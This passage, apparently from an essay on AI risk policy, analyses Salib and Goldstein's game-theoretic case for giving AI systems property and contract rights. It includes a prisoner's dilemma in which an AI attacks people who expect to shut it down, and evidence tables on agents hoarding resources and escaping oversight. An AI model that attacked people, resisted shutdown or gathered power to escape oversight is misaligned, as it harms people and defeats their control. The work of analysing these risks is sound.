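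| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The AI does better by attacking whether people attack it (1,000 instead of 0) or leave it alone (5,000 instead of 3,000). The same is true for people, which makes this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

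A right not to be deleted might not help either. Salib and Goldstein model it as a transfer, *x*, from people to an AI that obeys them. *T* is what people gain by exploiting an obedient AI without such a right. The AI prefers obeying to attacking only if *x* is more than 1,000, and people prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone only if *T* − *x* is more than 3,000. Both can hold only if *T* is more than 4,000. If *T* is 5,000, for example, a transfer of 1,500 works. The AI also has reason to doubt that people will honor the right, because they lose something by doing so.

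Contracts differ because both sides gain. People might give an AI computing power in exchange for a medical discovery, then trade with it again the next year. Suppose years of trade raise the value of peace from 3,000 to 6,000 for each side. Attacking a peaceful partner still brings only 5,000, so neither side wants to do it. But if one side expects an attack, it still does better by attacking first. Trade therefore makes peace possible without guaranteeing it. Salib and Goldstein see legal rights partly as a signal that people intend to cooperate.

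People could still trade with an AI that did everything better than they did. The AI's time would be valuable, so it could gain by leaving less valuable tasks to people. This stops working if the AI's scarcest resource is something people need to live, such as energy.

Salib and Goldstein would also attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid an AI to improve itself without human oversight or to buy weapons or political influence, and could require it to record how it used its computing power. Because the AI would own property, a court could fine it. They oppose rights to privacy, self-improvement and unsupervised copying, which could make AI systems harder to monitor or let their power grow too quickly.

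They acknowledge that rights could increase the danger if a moderately powerful AI used its earnings to become so strong that it neither feared a conflict nor gained from trade. They think this is less likely than a reduction in risk, but that judgement depends heavily on how likely conflict would be without rights. Let *q* be that likelihood, *w* the chance that people would win, and *h* the chance that rights would let the AI grow strong enough to defeat them later and that it would do so. Rights reduce the risk of defeat if

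*h* < *q*(1 − *w*).

In Salib and Goldstein's model, conflict without rights is almost certain, so *q* is close to 1. If people would win half the time, rights are safer as long as *h* is below 50%. But if *q* is only 20%, *h* has to be below 10%. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve, and they recognise that other games could describe the situation.

Separability complicates both policies. Withholding ownership doesn't prevent an AI from controlling money, since software can hold the private key to a wallet whatever the law says. Granting ownership might bring some of that money into registered accounts that a court could reach, but the AI would then keep its account when its principal disconnected it. This would weaken the principal's power to withdraw capacity and make the court's power to do so more important.

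Withholding rights seems the better policy for present systems. Salib and Goldstein themselves consider today's AI too weak for rights to make much difference to catastrophic risk. The shop's owner should also be able to take back the $500 in its agent's wallet. The case for rights would be stronger if AI systems had lasting goals of their own, people couldn't reliably shut them down, and there was good evidence that they kept their agreements.

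### What would strengthen or weaken these arguments?

| Argument | Evidence that would strengthen it | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Software without a body can do great harm | An agent completes a long physical project through suppliers who don't know its purpose | Suppliers reliably recognise and refuse test orders that add up to a harmful plan |
| Harmless parts can form a dangerous whole | Connected systems often fail safety tests that each part passed | Tests of the parts accurately predict how the whole behaves |
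| Purchasable capacity speeds up dangerous resource acquisition | Agents save money or computing power for later without instructions to do so | Agents with open-ended goals acquire only what they need, or monitoring stops them within minutes |
| A small group can do what once needed many people | Small teams with AI complete supervised, harmless test projects that similar teams without it can't | Practical skill remains the main obstacle, or screening catches most test orders |
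| People could gradually lose control | Organisations can't function after switching their agents off, and people's political influence falls along with their wages | Organisations regularly return work to people, and voters keep control as AI does more of the work |
| Correlated agents could cause a disaster | Agents built on the same model move money together during a real crisis, and the damage spreads beyond finance | Agents react differently to the same news, or automatic pauses contain the damage |
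| Property and contract rights for AI would reduce risk | Capable AI systems keep agreements even when breaking them would pay and nobody seems to be watching | AI systems use their earnings to escape oversight |
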